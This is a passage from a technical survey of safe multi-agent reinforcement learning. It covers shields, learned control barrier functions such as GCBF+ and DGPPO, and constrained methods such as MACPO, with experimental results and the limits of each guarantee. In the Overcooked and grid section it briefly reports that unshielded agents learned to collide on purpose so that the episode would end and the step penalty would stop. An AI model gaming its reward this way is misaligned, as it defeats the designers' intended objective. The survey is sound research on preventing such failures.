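In the example, the candidates for state 1 are "both left" and "both right", and those for state 2 are "A left, B right" and "A right, B left". The last condition requires B to keep either left or right. If B keeps left, the second condition rules out every candidate in which B turns right. The remaining candidates, "both left" and "A right, B left", form the protocol the naive algorithm missed.

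If the solver finds no solution, a shield may still exist for agents that remember more, but whether one exists is undecidable in general. Memory often helps. For example, if particles have momentum but observe only positions, it takes two successive observations to determine speed. Melcer and colleagues add memory by treating a short sequence of observations as a single longer one and rerunning the same algorithm.

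The formula grows quickly as the sequences get longer. For one six-by-six grid, it had 15,106 variables with no history, about 603,000 with one earlier observation and 25.8 million with two. The time needed to divide the shield rose from less than 0.1 seconds with no history to 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two.

### The Nearby-Obs and Flashlight experiments

Nearby-Obs is the first of two tests with unequal observations. Two agents must reach their goals on a map with walls, and they can see each other only within two cells. Both algorithms found shields without using history, because the only states an agent cannot tell apart are those in which its teammate is more than two cells away, and no pair of moves can cause a collision from that distance.

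On a map called ISR, with random starting positions and 50 training runs, unshielded agents committed 113.4 safety violations per 100 test episodes and scored 5.6. The score is the discounted total reward, in which reaching the goals earns 100. Agents scored 61.1 with a naive shield, 45.0 with a SAT-based shield and 61.8 with a centralised shield, all without violations. Melcer and colleagues see no reason other than chance for the two divided shields, naive and SAT-based, to differ when both exist. On the Pentagon map with fixed starting positions, unshielded agents committed 1,482 violations per 100 episodes.

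However, a shield does not ensure that agents learn the task. On the SUNY map with random starts, every group scored −49.0 with no variation between runs, which suggests that none of them learned to reach the goals. The unshielded agents committed 146.4 violations per 100 episodes, while the shielded agents committed none.

Flashlight is harder. Agents can see only adjacent cells and must move at every step, so they cannot play safe by standing still. Each has a flashlight that makes the agents visible to each other within five cells for one step and then needs several steps to recharge. The naive algorithm found no shield here, and the SAT-based one did. With random starts on a six-by-six grid, the average scores over ten training runs were:

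| Recharge steps | No history | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralised shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

When the flashlight recharges more slowly, the agents move for longer without knowing each other's positions, so a local shield has to block more actions. With a six-step recharge, agents using the best local shield scored about a quarter less than agents with no shield. The centralised shield, which uses the true positions of both agents, also prevented every violation but reduced the score much less. Most of the lost score therefore comes from staying safe without enough information. Memory recovers much of it, because a glimpse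 of the other agent limits where that agent can be for the next step or two.

On a ten-by-ten grid with a recharge time of two steps, agents with a local shield and a one-observation history scored 57.2, compared with 43.2 for unshielded agents and 16.9 for agents with a centralised shield, though the last two scores varied a lot between runs. Discussing another task, Melcer and colleagues suggest that central information may not help learning because a centralised shield blocks or permits actions for reasons the agent cannot observe, so the rules appear to change at random. With a recharge time of four steps, unshielded agents did better than those with the local shield, scoring 49.8 against −55.1.

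Test episodes make the unshielded agents look better than they were, because those episodes leave out the hundreds of thousands of violations the agents committed while learning across the experiments. After training with fixed starts on the small grid and recharge times of three to five steps, the unshielded agents had no violations and scored higher than agents with local shields. They had presumably learned a pair of routes that never meet. Violations in a simulator waste only computing time, so a designer who trains there and deploys to a fixed layout may reasonably prefer unshielded agents.

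### Tracking where the team could be

Each local shield in Yang and Yoshida's method keeps a list of all the situations the team could be in, given everything the agent has observed so far, whereas Melcer and colleagues store the last few observations.

The designer first writes a short program, with branches and loops if needed, that specifies which sets of states the team should move through. Software compiles it into a global Mealy machine, which has finitely many internal states and whose output depends on its current internal state and its input. The input is the true state of the environment, and the output is one set of permitted actions per agent, chosen so that every combination of the agents' permitted actions is safe.

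No robot has access to the true state, so the software then derives a local machine for each robot, which keeps a list of possible situations. At each step, the local machine computes what could follow from each situation and deletes the results that contradict the new observation. It then permits only the actions that the global machine would allow the robot in every remaining situation.

The two blind robots show how this works when observations are useless. Both robots know the starting layout, so each local machine begins with one layout on its list. The designer's program specifies three layouts in order, the last of which has both robots on their targets. Each machine permits only its own robot's half of a joint move that leads to the first of these layouts. After that move the robot still sees nothing, but its teammate was under the same restriction, so only one layout is possible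 and the list again has a single entry. The same reasoning applies to the second and third moves, so the robots in effect follow a fixed schedule. Yang and Yoshida checked the result with PRISM, a program that computes exact probabilities for models of this kind, and found zero probability of a collision or of a robot running out of permitted moves.

In their tests with two randomly moving robots on four-by-four grids, they also varied how far the robots could see. With the less restrictive of their two shields, the results were:

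| Shield | Observation radius | Collision | Shield failure | Both reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Less restrictive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| Less restrictive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| Less restrictive | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |

The shield prevented all collisions at every radius. Cutting the radius from 2 to 1 made little difference to how often the robots reached their targets, but cutting it to 0 reduced the rate by two thirds.

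A shield fails when a local machine has no action left to permit. For example, one situation on its list might require the robot to stay while another requires it to leave. If no action is acceptable in every listed situation, the machine outputs an error signal. About a third of runs ended this way at radius 0. With three robots on a grid of the same size, the failure rate was 41% at radius 1 and 2% at radius 2.

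The blind pair avoided this because their program left them no choice of moves. The less restrictive shield lets each robot choose among several moves, and every choice that a teammate cannot see adds entries to the teammate's list. Allowing more moves now can therefore leave a robot with no safe action later. The more cautious shield never failed in these tests, but it rarely let all the robots reach their targets.

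Yang and Yoshida count shield failures separately from collisions, but a real robot still has to do something when its shield fails. Stopping may be safe in an empty aisle but not in the path of a teammate whose shield relies on the robot moving. The SAT-based method has an advantage because it either leaves each robot an allowed action after every observation or reports failure before deployment. Yang and Yoshida plan to add the SAT-based method to their own software, which currently divides each joint permission separately.

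They also trained two robots on a three-by-three grid with Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated value for each state and action. Robots trained with a collision penalty collided less over time but did not stop entirely. Shielded robots never collided. The less restrictive shield gave the highest rate of reaching targets, whether it was present during training or added only afterwards. With the cautious shield, trained robots did little better than robots acting at random.

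### Shields that rely on promises

All these methods need a model of the whole team, which becomes unmanageable as the team grows. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes a small shield for each agent from only the variables it observes.

Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random. Each of the others observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, it chooses to brake, accelerate or hold its speed. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop.

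Most cars in the line cannot have a shield that maintains the gap ahead. A car in the middle cannot stop the car behind from ramming it, and once wrecked it cannot control the gap in front. The shield computation has to allow for this possibility, so it finds no safe action.

Drivers assume that the car behind will brake, and assume-guarantee reasoning makes that assumption rigorous for a line of cars. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap ahead without relying on another car's shield. The second car's shield is then computed in a model that excludes collisions from behind, because the rearmost car's shield already prevents them. The third car's shield relies on the second's, and so on up the line. Each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, so the reasoning isn't circular.

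Local shields were much faster to compute than a centralised one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it.

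A second example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a tank that must not overflow. Two of the units supply consumers, and their tanks must not run empty either. Unit 9 cannot keep its tank from running empty on its own, because its only outside supplier may deliver less than the consumers draw. It needs a guarantee that the units upstream will not run dry, and those units need guarantees in turn. The shields took less than a second to compute.

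In the driving task, the shielded cars were safe but did not achieve the best score. The score was the sum of the cars' gaps over a 100-second episode, so driving closer together gave a lower, better result. Shielded cars reached 26,435. Unshielded cars usually ended above 100,000, mainly because of crash penalties, but the best unshielded policy reached 16,854. Brorholt and colleagues found that its cars followed each other very closely and risked crashing.

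People have to write the promises by hand, and the order must not contain loops. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) relaxes both requirements. Its software searches through possible sets of promises, and agents may rely on each other.

When agents rely on each other's promises, the safety argument can become circular: A is safe because B behaves, and B behaves because A is safe. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises together, one time step at a time. They verify that every promise holds at the start. They also look for a region of states in which each agent has a set of permitted actions such that no combination of them can break a promise or take the team out of the region. If the team starts inside such a region, the promises hold at the first step, therefore at the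 second, and so on indefinitely.

In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a runner passes through. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. Without promises, a door holder might walk away at any moment, so the ordinary shield has to bar the runner from the doors. If the holders promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

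Promises can also correct a poorly assigned right of way. If a divided shield gives B priority at the crossing while A has the urgent parcel, the team loses deliveries without becoming safer. The software of Adalat and colleagues prepares a library of verified sets of promises, considering up to 12,001 and accepting up to 390 in the largest environments. During training, another algorithm tries these sets and favours those that earn the most reward. It switches only between episodes, so the team never mixes two sets. In three of the environments, no ordinary divided shield existed for the chosen safety rule. Where one existed, promises led to higher rewards.

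Their result on recovering the best safe policy assumes that agents observe the full state. For decentralised use, each agent must also work out its permitted actions from its own observations, which limited sensors may prevent.

Splitting a model into parts also helps with a single agent. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) compute the parts in parallel and pass information between them.

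### Learning a shield from collisions

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) deals with cases where there is no model or even a written safety rule. The agents learn which joint actions are unsafe by taking them and receiving a signal when a violation occurs.

Each agent $i$ has a neural network that gives every one of its actions a safety score $F_i$ between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. Training combines the individual scores into a score for the joint action $a$ in state $s$:

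$$F(s,a) = \max\big(D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\big).$$

$D$ is another network, used only in training. If a joint action causes a collision, training pushes $F$ towards zero. Since $F$ is never smaller than the lowest individual score, at least one agent's score for its part of the action must also fall, and that agent stops taking it. $D$ covers safe joint actions that individual permissions have to exclude, such as B entering the crossing while A waits, even though A has the right of way. Each network also divides its scores by the highest one, so some action always scores 1 and no agent is left without an allowed action.

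Melcer and colleagues ran ten trials on a grid and ten on each of two layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Violations fell to zero per episode in both domains. On the grid, unshielded agents first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and so stopped the small penalty for each step. The learned shield soon prevented these collisions. In Overcooked, shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents trained with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful.

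The method needs no model, but it has major limitations in return. Agents must observe the full state, and every state must have a safe action, which excludes vehicles that need room to brake. Violations occur while the shield is learning. A test with zero violations is evidence only about the situations that came up, whereas a computed shield covers every situation in its model.

### What the guarantee depends on

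A computed shield guarantees safety in an abstract model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which a team that avoids the model's bad states also avoids unsafe states in the real environment. Every real state must correspond to a state in the model, and the model must include every transition and observation that can occur in reality. Every state that is unsafe in reality must also count as bad in the model.

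Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that for a single agent, a shield against bad states remains valid even if the model includes extra transitions that never happen. The Flashlight abstraction uses this freedom. Instead of tracking battery charge, it allows the light to fail at any attempt to turn it on.

The guarantee fails if the abstraction omits an event that can happen, and such omissions are easy to overlook. Melcer and colleagues admit that several early versions of their own abstractions contained "subtle but serious bugs", even though they modeled only small grids. Suppose the floor near the wall is sometimes wet, and braking there may not slow the robot. A shield computed without this possibility will let the robot approach at speed 3 with three free cells ahead, and a single slip then makes a crash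 unavoidable.

Adding the slip to the model causes the opposite problem. The fixpoint computation ignores probabilities, so it has to allow for a robot that slips at every step until it hits the wall. It then marks every state with a moving robot as Unsafe, however far away the wall is, and the shield keeps the robot parked. If each braking attempt independently fails with probability 1 in 100, a robot at speed 1 with one free cell ahead would crash only one time in 10,000. To use that fact, a designer has to accept a small probability of harm instead of requiring zero violations.

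Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield for a single agent when the probabilities are unknown. They estimate a range for each probability from sampled data, and the shield keeps the risk below a chosen limit even for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, because the data may be unrepresentative. Their experiments confirm that shields using single best estimates instead of ranges can exceed the limit.

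The guarantee also requires every agent to follow the same protocol. At the crossing, one valid shield gives A the right of way and another gives it to B. If a botched software update leaves A running the first and B the second, both have permission to enter. The local machines of Yang and Yoshida can also fail if a robot misses a step, because its list of possible situations may then no longer contain the real one.

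Pedestrians follow no protocol, so the designer has to treat them as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues treat the front car. The shield must then be safe for every movement a person can make in the model, which may leave the robots few permitted moves in a busy aisle.

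## Barrier functions learned for moving robots

A shield's list of states suits robots on a grid, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't all be listed. A control barrier function instead uses a formula or neural network to compute a number $B$ from the state. The system is safe while $B \le 0$, and the robots may take only actions that keep $B$ from rising too quickly towards zero.

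### The barrier condition and its proof

Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the team takes joint action $u$ in state $x$. In the definition that Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, use, $B$ is a discrete-time control barrier function if every state with $B(x) \le 0$ has some joint action $u$ such that

$$B(f(x,u)) \le B(x) - \alpha(B(x)).$$

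Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(-r) > -r$ for every $r>0$. The usual choice is $\alpha(r) = ar$ with $a$ between 0 and 1.

With $\alpha(r) = 0.3r$ and $B = -2$, the next value may not exceed $-2 + 0.6 = -1.4$. If $B$ reaches $-1.4$, the limit for the following step is $-0.98$. Each step may use up at most 30% of the remaining margin, so $B$ can approach zero but never cross it.

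For the general proof, suppose $B(x) = -r$ with $r > 0$, and the team takes an action that meets the condition. The next value is at most $-r - \alpha(-r)$, which is less than $-r + r = 0$ because $\alpha(-r) > -r$. If $B(x) = 0$, the next value is at most 0 because $\alpha(0) = 0$. A team that starts with $B \le 0$ and meets the condition at every step therefore keeps $B \le 0$. If every collision state has $B > 0$, the team never collides.

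Finding a suitable $B$ is the hard part. For the robot that drives towards a wall and can change its speed by only one per step, distance alone is not a barrier function. Suppose $B$ is minus the number of free cells ahead. With two free cells, $B$ is −2. At speed 3 the robot can slow only to 2, which uses up both cells and raises $B$ to 0. This is above the limit of −1.4, so no action meets the condition.

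A robot at speed $v$ needs $v(v-1)/2$ cells to stop, which suggests

$$B = \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - \text{free cells}.$$

Braking leaves $B$ unchanged, so whenever $B \le 0$ the robot can meet the condition by braking. At speed 3 with two free cells, $B$ is 1 and a crash is unavoidable.

### Safety filters and deadlock

Engineers commonly put a barrier function into a safety filter. A nominal controller, designed to reach the goal without regard to collisions, proposes an action $u_{\text{nom}}$. The filter then finds the closest action that meets the barrier condition:

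$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(f(x,u)) \le B(x) - \alpha(B(x)).$$

In continuous time, this problem is easy to solve if the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, and a standard solver can run many times a second. In discrete time, the condition can be nonlinear, which can make the problem much harder.

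The filter minimises the change to the current action without accounting for the rest of the journey. Suppose a wide shelf stands between a robot and its goal, and the nominal controller always steers straight at the goal. Close to the shelf, the safe action closest to the proposed one may be to stop, and the same thing happens at every later step. Driving around the shelf would require a large change to the current action, and the filter does not count the later benefit. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can deadlock in the same way, staying safe but making no further progress on their deliveries.

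### One function for any number of robots

A barrier function of the joint state works for only one team size, and a robot with limited sensors cannot evaluate it. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with a graph control barrier function. Every robot applies the same function to its own observation of robots within a sensing radius $R$ and nearby obstacles that its lidar (a laser range finder) detects. The team's barrier value is the highest of the individual values, so the team is safe if every robot's value is at or below zero.

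The barrier function is a graph neural network. It encodes each neighbour separately, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the weighted results and turns the sum into one number. Because it sums over neighbours, the same network works for any number of them.

A robot's barrier value can jump when a neighbour enters or leaves its sensing range. Suppose robot A's value is −0.2 when it senses no neighbours. When robot B comes within range, the sum gains a term and A's value could jump to +0.1, although neither robot broke the condition beforehand. In continuous time, the safety proof relies on the value changing smoothly, so a jump invalidates it. The definition in GCBF+ therefore requires that a neighbour at distance $R$ affect neither the value nor its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues did not train for this explicitly, but found that the learned weights approached zero near the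 edge of the sensing range.

The 2025 paper shows that jumps are less of a problem in discrete time, where they do no harm as long as the condition holds from one step to the next. One way to ensure this is to give zero weight to every neighbour farther away than $R - 2\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the greatest distance an agent can travel in one step. In the paper's lidar simulations, $R$ is 0.5 and the speed limit of 10 would allow an agent to travel 0.3 in one step. $R - 2\bar d$ is then negative, so an agent would have to ignore all its neighbours. Agents that start at rest cannot reach that speed within an episode, but the example shows that a trained network can behave very differently from what a sufficient condition requires.

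Zhang and colleagues also prove that a function valid for a certain number of agents is valid for any larger number. The threshold is the most agents that fit within a radius of $2R + 2\bar d$. For agents of radius 0.05, the threshold is several hundred, but they trained the networks with only eight. The proof assumes that each agent's motion depends only on its own state and action, so it does not cover robots that push a box together.

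### GCBF+ in simulation and on drones

GCBF+ trains a barrier function and a policy together. It needs a known control-affine model of the robots' motion and a nominal controller that can reach the goal. During training, a central solver applies the safety filter to all agents at once, and the policy learns to imitate the solver's outputs from local observations. After training, each robot can run the 1.5-megabyte policy without the solver.

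The barrier network learns from labelled states. A state counts as unsafe if an agent has collided, and as safe if the current policy can continue from it for a fixed number of steps, usually 32, without a collision. Other states get no label, because an agent that has not yet crashed may already be moving too fast to stop. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of steps to four, the safety rate fell.

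Training used 8 agents, and tests used up to 1,024. The tests covered three trained policies, with 32 random starts for each. The safety rate remained above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. In tests with 128 obstacles, over 98% of agents reached their goals safely in teams of both 256 and 1,024. Those agents had more room, however, with about one per unit of area in the two-dimensional tests, compared with 16 in the most crowded test without obstacles.

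The strongest competitor was InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method with a collision penalty in its reward. On a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, GCBF+ had a 45% higher success rate than InforMARL. But as the space became more crowded, fewer GCBF+ agents reached their goals, while nearly all InforMARL agents still did, though with more collisions. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was deadlocks that the nominal controller could not resolve. Their claim that GCBF+ avoids the usual trade-off between safety and performance is hard to reconcile with this result.

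In flight tests, Crazyflie drones hovered in a circle, then each swapped places with the drone opposite. Six drones did this 32 times without a collision, and eight more times around large fixed obstacles. If the 32 flights were independent, we can be about 95% confident that the collision rate under the same conditions is below 9%. In other tests, drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved around and landed on moving ground robots. The flights are weaker evidence about limited sensing, because the drones carried no lidar. The researchers simulated lidar readings from the drones' known positions, and a laptop computed the commands for the whole swarm.

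### Learning without a model or a nominal controller

The 2025 method, DGPPO, needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a nominal controller. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, and its barrier function comes from the policy's own future. Let $h$ be positive when an agent is unsafe, as in the zero-violation constraint. For a fixed policy without randomness, define

$$V(x) = \max_{k \ge 0} h(x_k), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

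This is the worst violation that will ever occur if the team follows the policy from state $x$. A negative $V$ measures how close the team will come to a violation.

$V$ is always a barrier function. The worst value of $h$ from now on is either the current value or the worst value from the next step on, so $V(x) = \max\{h(x), V(x')\}$, where $x'$ is the next state. Therefore $V(x') \le V(x)$. When $V(x) \le 0$, $\alpha(V(x))$ is also at most zero, so the barrier condition $V(x') \le V(x) - \alpha(V(x))$ holds.

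In the wall example, let $h$ be minus the number of free cells and let the policy always brake. The robot stops after $v(v-1)/2$ cells, so $V$ equals $v(v-1)/2$ minus the number of free cells. This is the same barrier function derived earlier from the stopping distance, but a learning algorithm can estimate it from recorded runs. But a bad policy gives a poor barrier function. If the robot never brakes, $V$ is positive whenever it is moving towards the wall, so hardly any state counts as safe.

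DGPPO therefore improves the policy and the barrier function together, repeating these steps:

1. Run the policy with random actions drawn from its probabilities, and record the task cost (lower is better). The randomness lets the agents discover better actions.
2. Run the policy again, always taking the most probable action, and use these runs to train a network that estimates $V$ from each agent's observation. The proof requires a policy without randomness.
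3. For each step of the random runs, compute the violation $C = \max\{0,\ V(o') - V(o) + \alpha(V(o))\}$, where $o$ and $o'$ are the agent's observations before and after the step.
4. If $C$ is zero, adjust the policy to reduce the task cost. If $C$ is positive, ignore the task for that step and adjust the policy to reduce $C$.

When $V = -2$ and $\alpha(r) = 0.3r$, the next value of $V$ can be at most −1.4. The task determines the update if an action leads to −1.5. An action that leads to −1 violates the limit by 0.4, so safety determines the update even though the agent is still some way from danger.

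Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder rule, under which the algorithm optimizes for the task only when the recorded runs contain no violations. The resulting policies were safe but did the task badly, because the algorithm rarely got to optimize for it. They also tried limiting the average of $V(o') - V(o) + \alpha(V(o))$ without setting negative values to zero. The resulting policy was unsafe, since a wide margin in one state can offset a violation in another.

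A theorem shows that, under the step-by-step rule, the task updates would not interfere with the safety updates if changing the policy in one state left it unchanged in all others, as in a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues cannot guarantee this for a neural network, which shares its parameters between states. To compensate, they multiply the safety updates by a weight, chosen by trial and error, that starts at 1 and doubles halfway and again three-quarters of the way through training.

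### How DGPPO performed

The main tests used three agents in seven simulated tasks. In four, agents with lidar avoided each other and three obstacles while they reached assigned goals, covered a set of goals, formed a line or steered like bicycles. In two others they pushed a box from the inside, and in the last they turned a heavy bar to a target angle. The baselines were InforMARL with several fixed penalties and one rising penalty, and several settings of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses Lagrange multipliers. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested each trained policy from 32 starting positions.

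Among the methods with a safety rate near 100%, DGPPO had the lowest task cost, and it used the same settings in every task. Penalties and multipliers tended to produce policies that were either safe or productive, depending on the setting, and a setting that worked in one task could fail in another. The released code for MAPPO-Lagrangian changes its multipliers at a rate of only $10^{-7}$. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate to 0.1, cost and safety fluctuated sharply during training.

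DGPPO collects twice as much data per update as the baselines because it uses two kinds of run. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubled the data for the three best baselines in the bar-turning task. Some improved and some got worse, but DGPPO still outperformed all three.

Other experiments changed one part of DGPPO at a time:

- With $a = 0$, $V$ may never rise, and the agents became overcautious. With $a = 1.2$, which breaks the requirement that $\alpha(-r) > -r$, they became unsafe. The values tested between 0 and 1 made little difference.
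- Training $V$ on the random runs worsened both safety and task cost.
- Using $h$ itself as the barrier function lowered the safety rate by about 15% in a box-pushing task. This is the same mistake as using distance alone for the robot near the wall.
- Constraining $h$ directly, with no barrier function at all, was worse still.

Zhang and colleagues also trained DGPPO with eight agents and tested it with more at the same density. The safety rate was 100% with 8 agents, 98.7% with 32 and 98.5% with 512, so about eight of the 512 agents become unsafe in an average run. Zhang and colleagues say DGPPO cannot be deployed at much higher densities than it was trained on.

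### Where the guarantee can fail

The exact $V$ of any policy, even a bad one, satisfies the barrier condition automatically, so satisfying it doesn't show that the policy is safe. The policy will stay safe from a starting state exactly when $V$ is at or below zero there. DGPPO's certificate is therefore only as reliable as the network's estimate of $V$. That estimate is still a valuable training signal because it can predict a collision many steps ahead.

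A guarantee requires the learned function to meet the condition in every state the team can reach, but training tests it only in the states that come up. If the network outputs −0.1 for a rare meeting of three robots at a corner where the true value is +0.1, the robots can collide there even if they rarely collide elsewhere. In principle, a program could check the network over all states, but in the GCBF+ paper, Zhang and colleagues call such verification difficult, if not impossible. The proof for DGPPO also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, so it does not cover a wheel that sometimes slips.

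Zhang and colleagues' result for teams also requires each agent's local observation to be enough to determine its worst future violation, a condition that partial observability can easily break. Suppose robot A approaches the warehouse crossing and senses no other robot. If the other aisle is empty, A's worst future value is −0.3. If robot B is behind the shelf, the value is +0.1 and the two will collide. A's observation is identical in both cases, so no function of that observation can be right in both. A network trained to minimise squared error learns roughly the average. If B is there one time in twenty, the average is $0.95 \times (-0.3) + 0.05 \times 0.1 = -0.28$, so A appears safe by a comfortable margin even when B is there. A shield would instead permit only actions that are safe in both cases.

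This can happen even without shelves. In DGPPO's lidar tasks, agents sense each other at a distance of 0.5, collide at 0.1 and can brake at a rate of 1. Two agents approaching head-on at speed $v$ need a combined distance of $v^2$ to stop, but have only 0.4 once they sense each other. Above a speed of about 0.63, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. They might still be able to swerve, but nearby walls may make that impossible. GCBF+ avoids the issue by assuming a sensing radius large enough that a safe action exists whenever an obstacle comes into view.

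Robots that A cannot sense can also affect it, since B may have to dodge robot C and B's movement affects A. Over a long enough period, the worst violation can depend on almost any robot in the building. Memory helps because A may have seen B or C earlier. Messages also help, and the two layers of information exchange in DGPPO's policy network can pass on information from a neighbour's neighbour. Real robots would need a working radio link for this.

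### Later variants

*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, by Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), makes GCBF+ learn more from the same data. Shifting an entire scene sideways or rotating it about a vertical axis doesn't change the danger of a collision. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, whereas Bousias and colleagues build it into the network's structure. With 64 simulated quadcopters, the safety rate was 98.8%, compared with 96.5% for GCBF+. The method still needs a nominal controller and known dynamics. The paper proves that symmetric barrier functions keep a system safe if they are valid, but not that training produces a valid one.

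Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, drop the nominal controller but keep the known control-affine dynamics. They criticise DGPPO's schedule of safety weights as a heuristic that makes agents overcautious in dense surroundings. Their method learns the cost of reaching the goal from each position, and combines the direction that reduces this cost with the direction that improves safety. A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between the two. It is zero if heading for the goal already satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it. They derive an exact formula for this multiplier, but it assumes exact cost and barrier functions, and the method has only neural approximations of both. The formula also depends on the neighbours' current actions, which an agent cannot observe before choosing its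 own.

A central planner can reduce how often robots need their barrier function. The planner in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) generates routes for the whole team in advance, and GCBF+ handles collision avoidance along the way. The planner simulates how the GCBF+ controllers will interact and adjusts the routes accordingly. With 32 agents, collisions caused failures in 10.9% of cases, compared with 34.4% when a standard planner chose each agent's route separately.

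GCBF+ was also much less safe in crowds. On a larger map, its safety rate fell from 95% with 32 agents to 42% with 128. Eappen and colleagues point out that the original GCBF+ tests used a map roughly three times the size of theirs to get a reasonable safety rate with 128 agents. The theorem about teams of any size assumes a valid barrier function, and a network trained in sparse conditions may not provide one in dense conditions. Eappen and colleagues still assume accurate dynamics, and they report deadlocks on cluttered maps.

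Some methods are called barrier functions but lack the proof of safety that the name implies. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) studies four agents that patrol a network of up to 200 locations and share no information, even during training. Uncertainty about a target location grows by 1 per step until an agent visits, and "safety" means that no target's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Each agent uses a neural network to estimate the uncertainty at every location. A filter then blocks moves to any location whose estimate is less than 90% of the highest estimate across all locations. If this blocks every move, the agent goes to the reachable location with the highest estimate.

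Rogalski and Welikala rightly call this filter a heuristic, because it never checks how a safety value changes from one step to the next and it acts on estimates that may be wrong. They also set the threshold equal to the number of time steps, so a target that starts at zero uncertainty could not exceed it even if no agent ever visited.

The filter nevertheless cut average total uncertainty from 3,006.0 to 1,736.3, and without it the team did no better than moving at random. A centralised learning method scored 2,356.7, but Rogalski and Welikala trained it with only one random seed, compared with three for their own method. But the centralised method's longest gap between visits to a target averaged 322 steps, against 1,177 for theirs, even though the filter was meant to prevent neglect.

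## Simulation experiments with a budget for harm

A harm budget requires only a number that records damage, so researchers can use it even for tasks where they can't separate safe states from unsafe ones, as shields and barrier functions require. Gu and colleagues introduced MACPO (Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two algorithms that most later work builds on or uses for comparison. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a budget to MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for teams. Both algorithms train the agents in a simulator and give each agent a limit on its own expected harm cost.

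### How the agents update their policies

Both algorithms use reward and cost advantages, which critics estimate during training. An action's reward advantage is the expected return after the team takes it, minus the expected return from the team's usual behaviour in the same state. The cost advantage is the corresponding difference in expected harm. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 is expected to bring two more units of reward than usual and three more units of harm.

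The agents then update their policies one at a time, in a random order, because simultaneous updates can leave the team no better off. In the warehouse crossing, suppose A drives fast and B slowly, which yields 6 deliveries. If both update at once, A slows down because two slow robots make 7 deliveries, and B speeds up because two fast ones make 10. They swap speeds and still make 6 deliveries. If B updates first, it speeds up, and A then takes B's new speed into account and stays fast. If A updates first, it slows down and B stays slow. The random order can therefore decide which convention a team learns.

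Real updates are much smaller than a switch from slow to fast. The advantages apply to the old behaviour and become unreliable as the agents move away from it, so each agent must stay within a trust region, a limit on how far its new policy may differ from its old one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

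One round of MACPO goes as follows:

1. Run the current joint policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate the reward advantages for the team and the cost advantages for each agent.
3. Put the agents in a random order.
4. Let the first agent find the change that most increases the expected reward advantage, while its estimated harm cost stays within its budget and its average KL divergence stays within the trust region.
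5. If the new policy exceeds the budget anyway, because step 4 uses approximations, replace it with a step that only reduces harm.
6. Adjust the reward advantages for the first agent's new policy, then let the next agent repeat steps 4 and 5.

Step 4 is slow for large networks because it needs second derivatives. MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces it with simpler gradient steps on a combined score, the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. It also replaces the explicit trust region with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round.

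### How the multiplier moves

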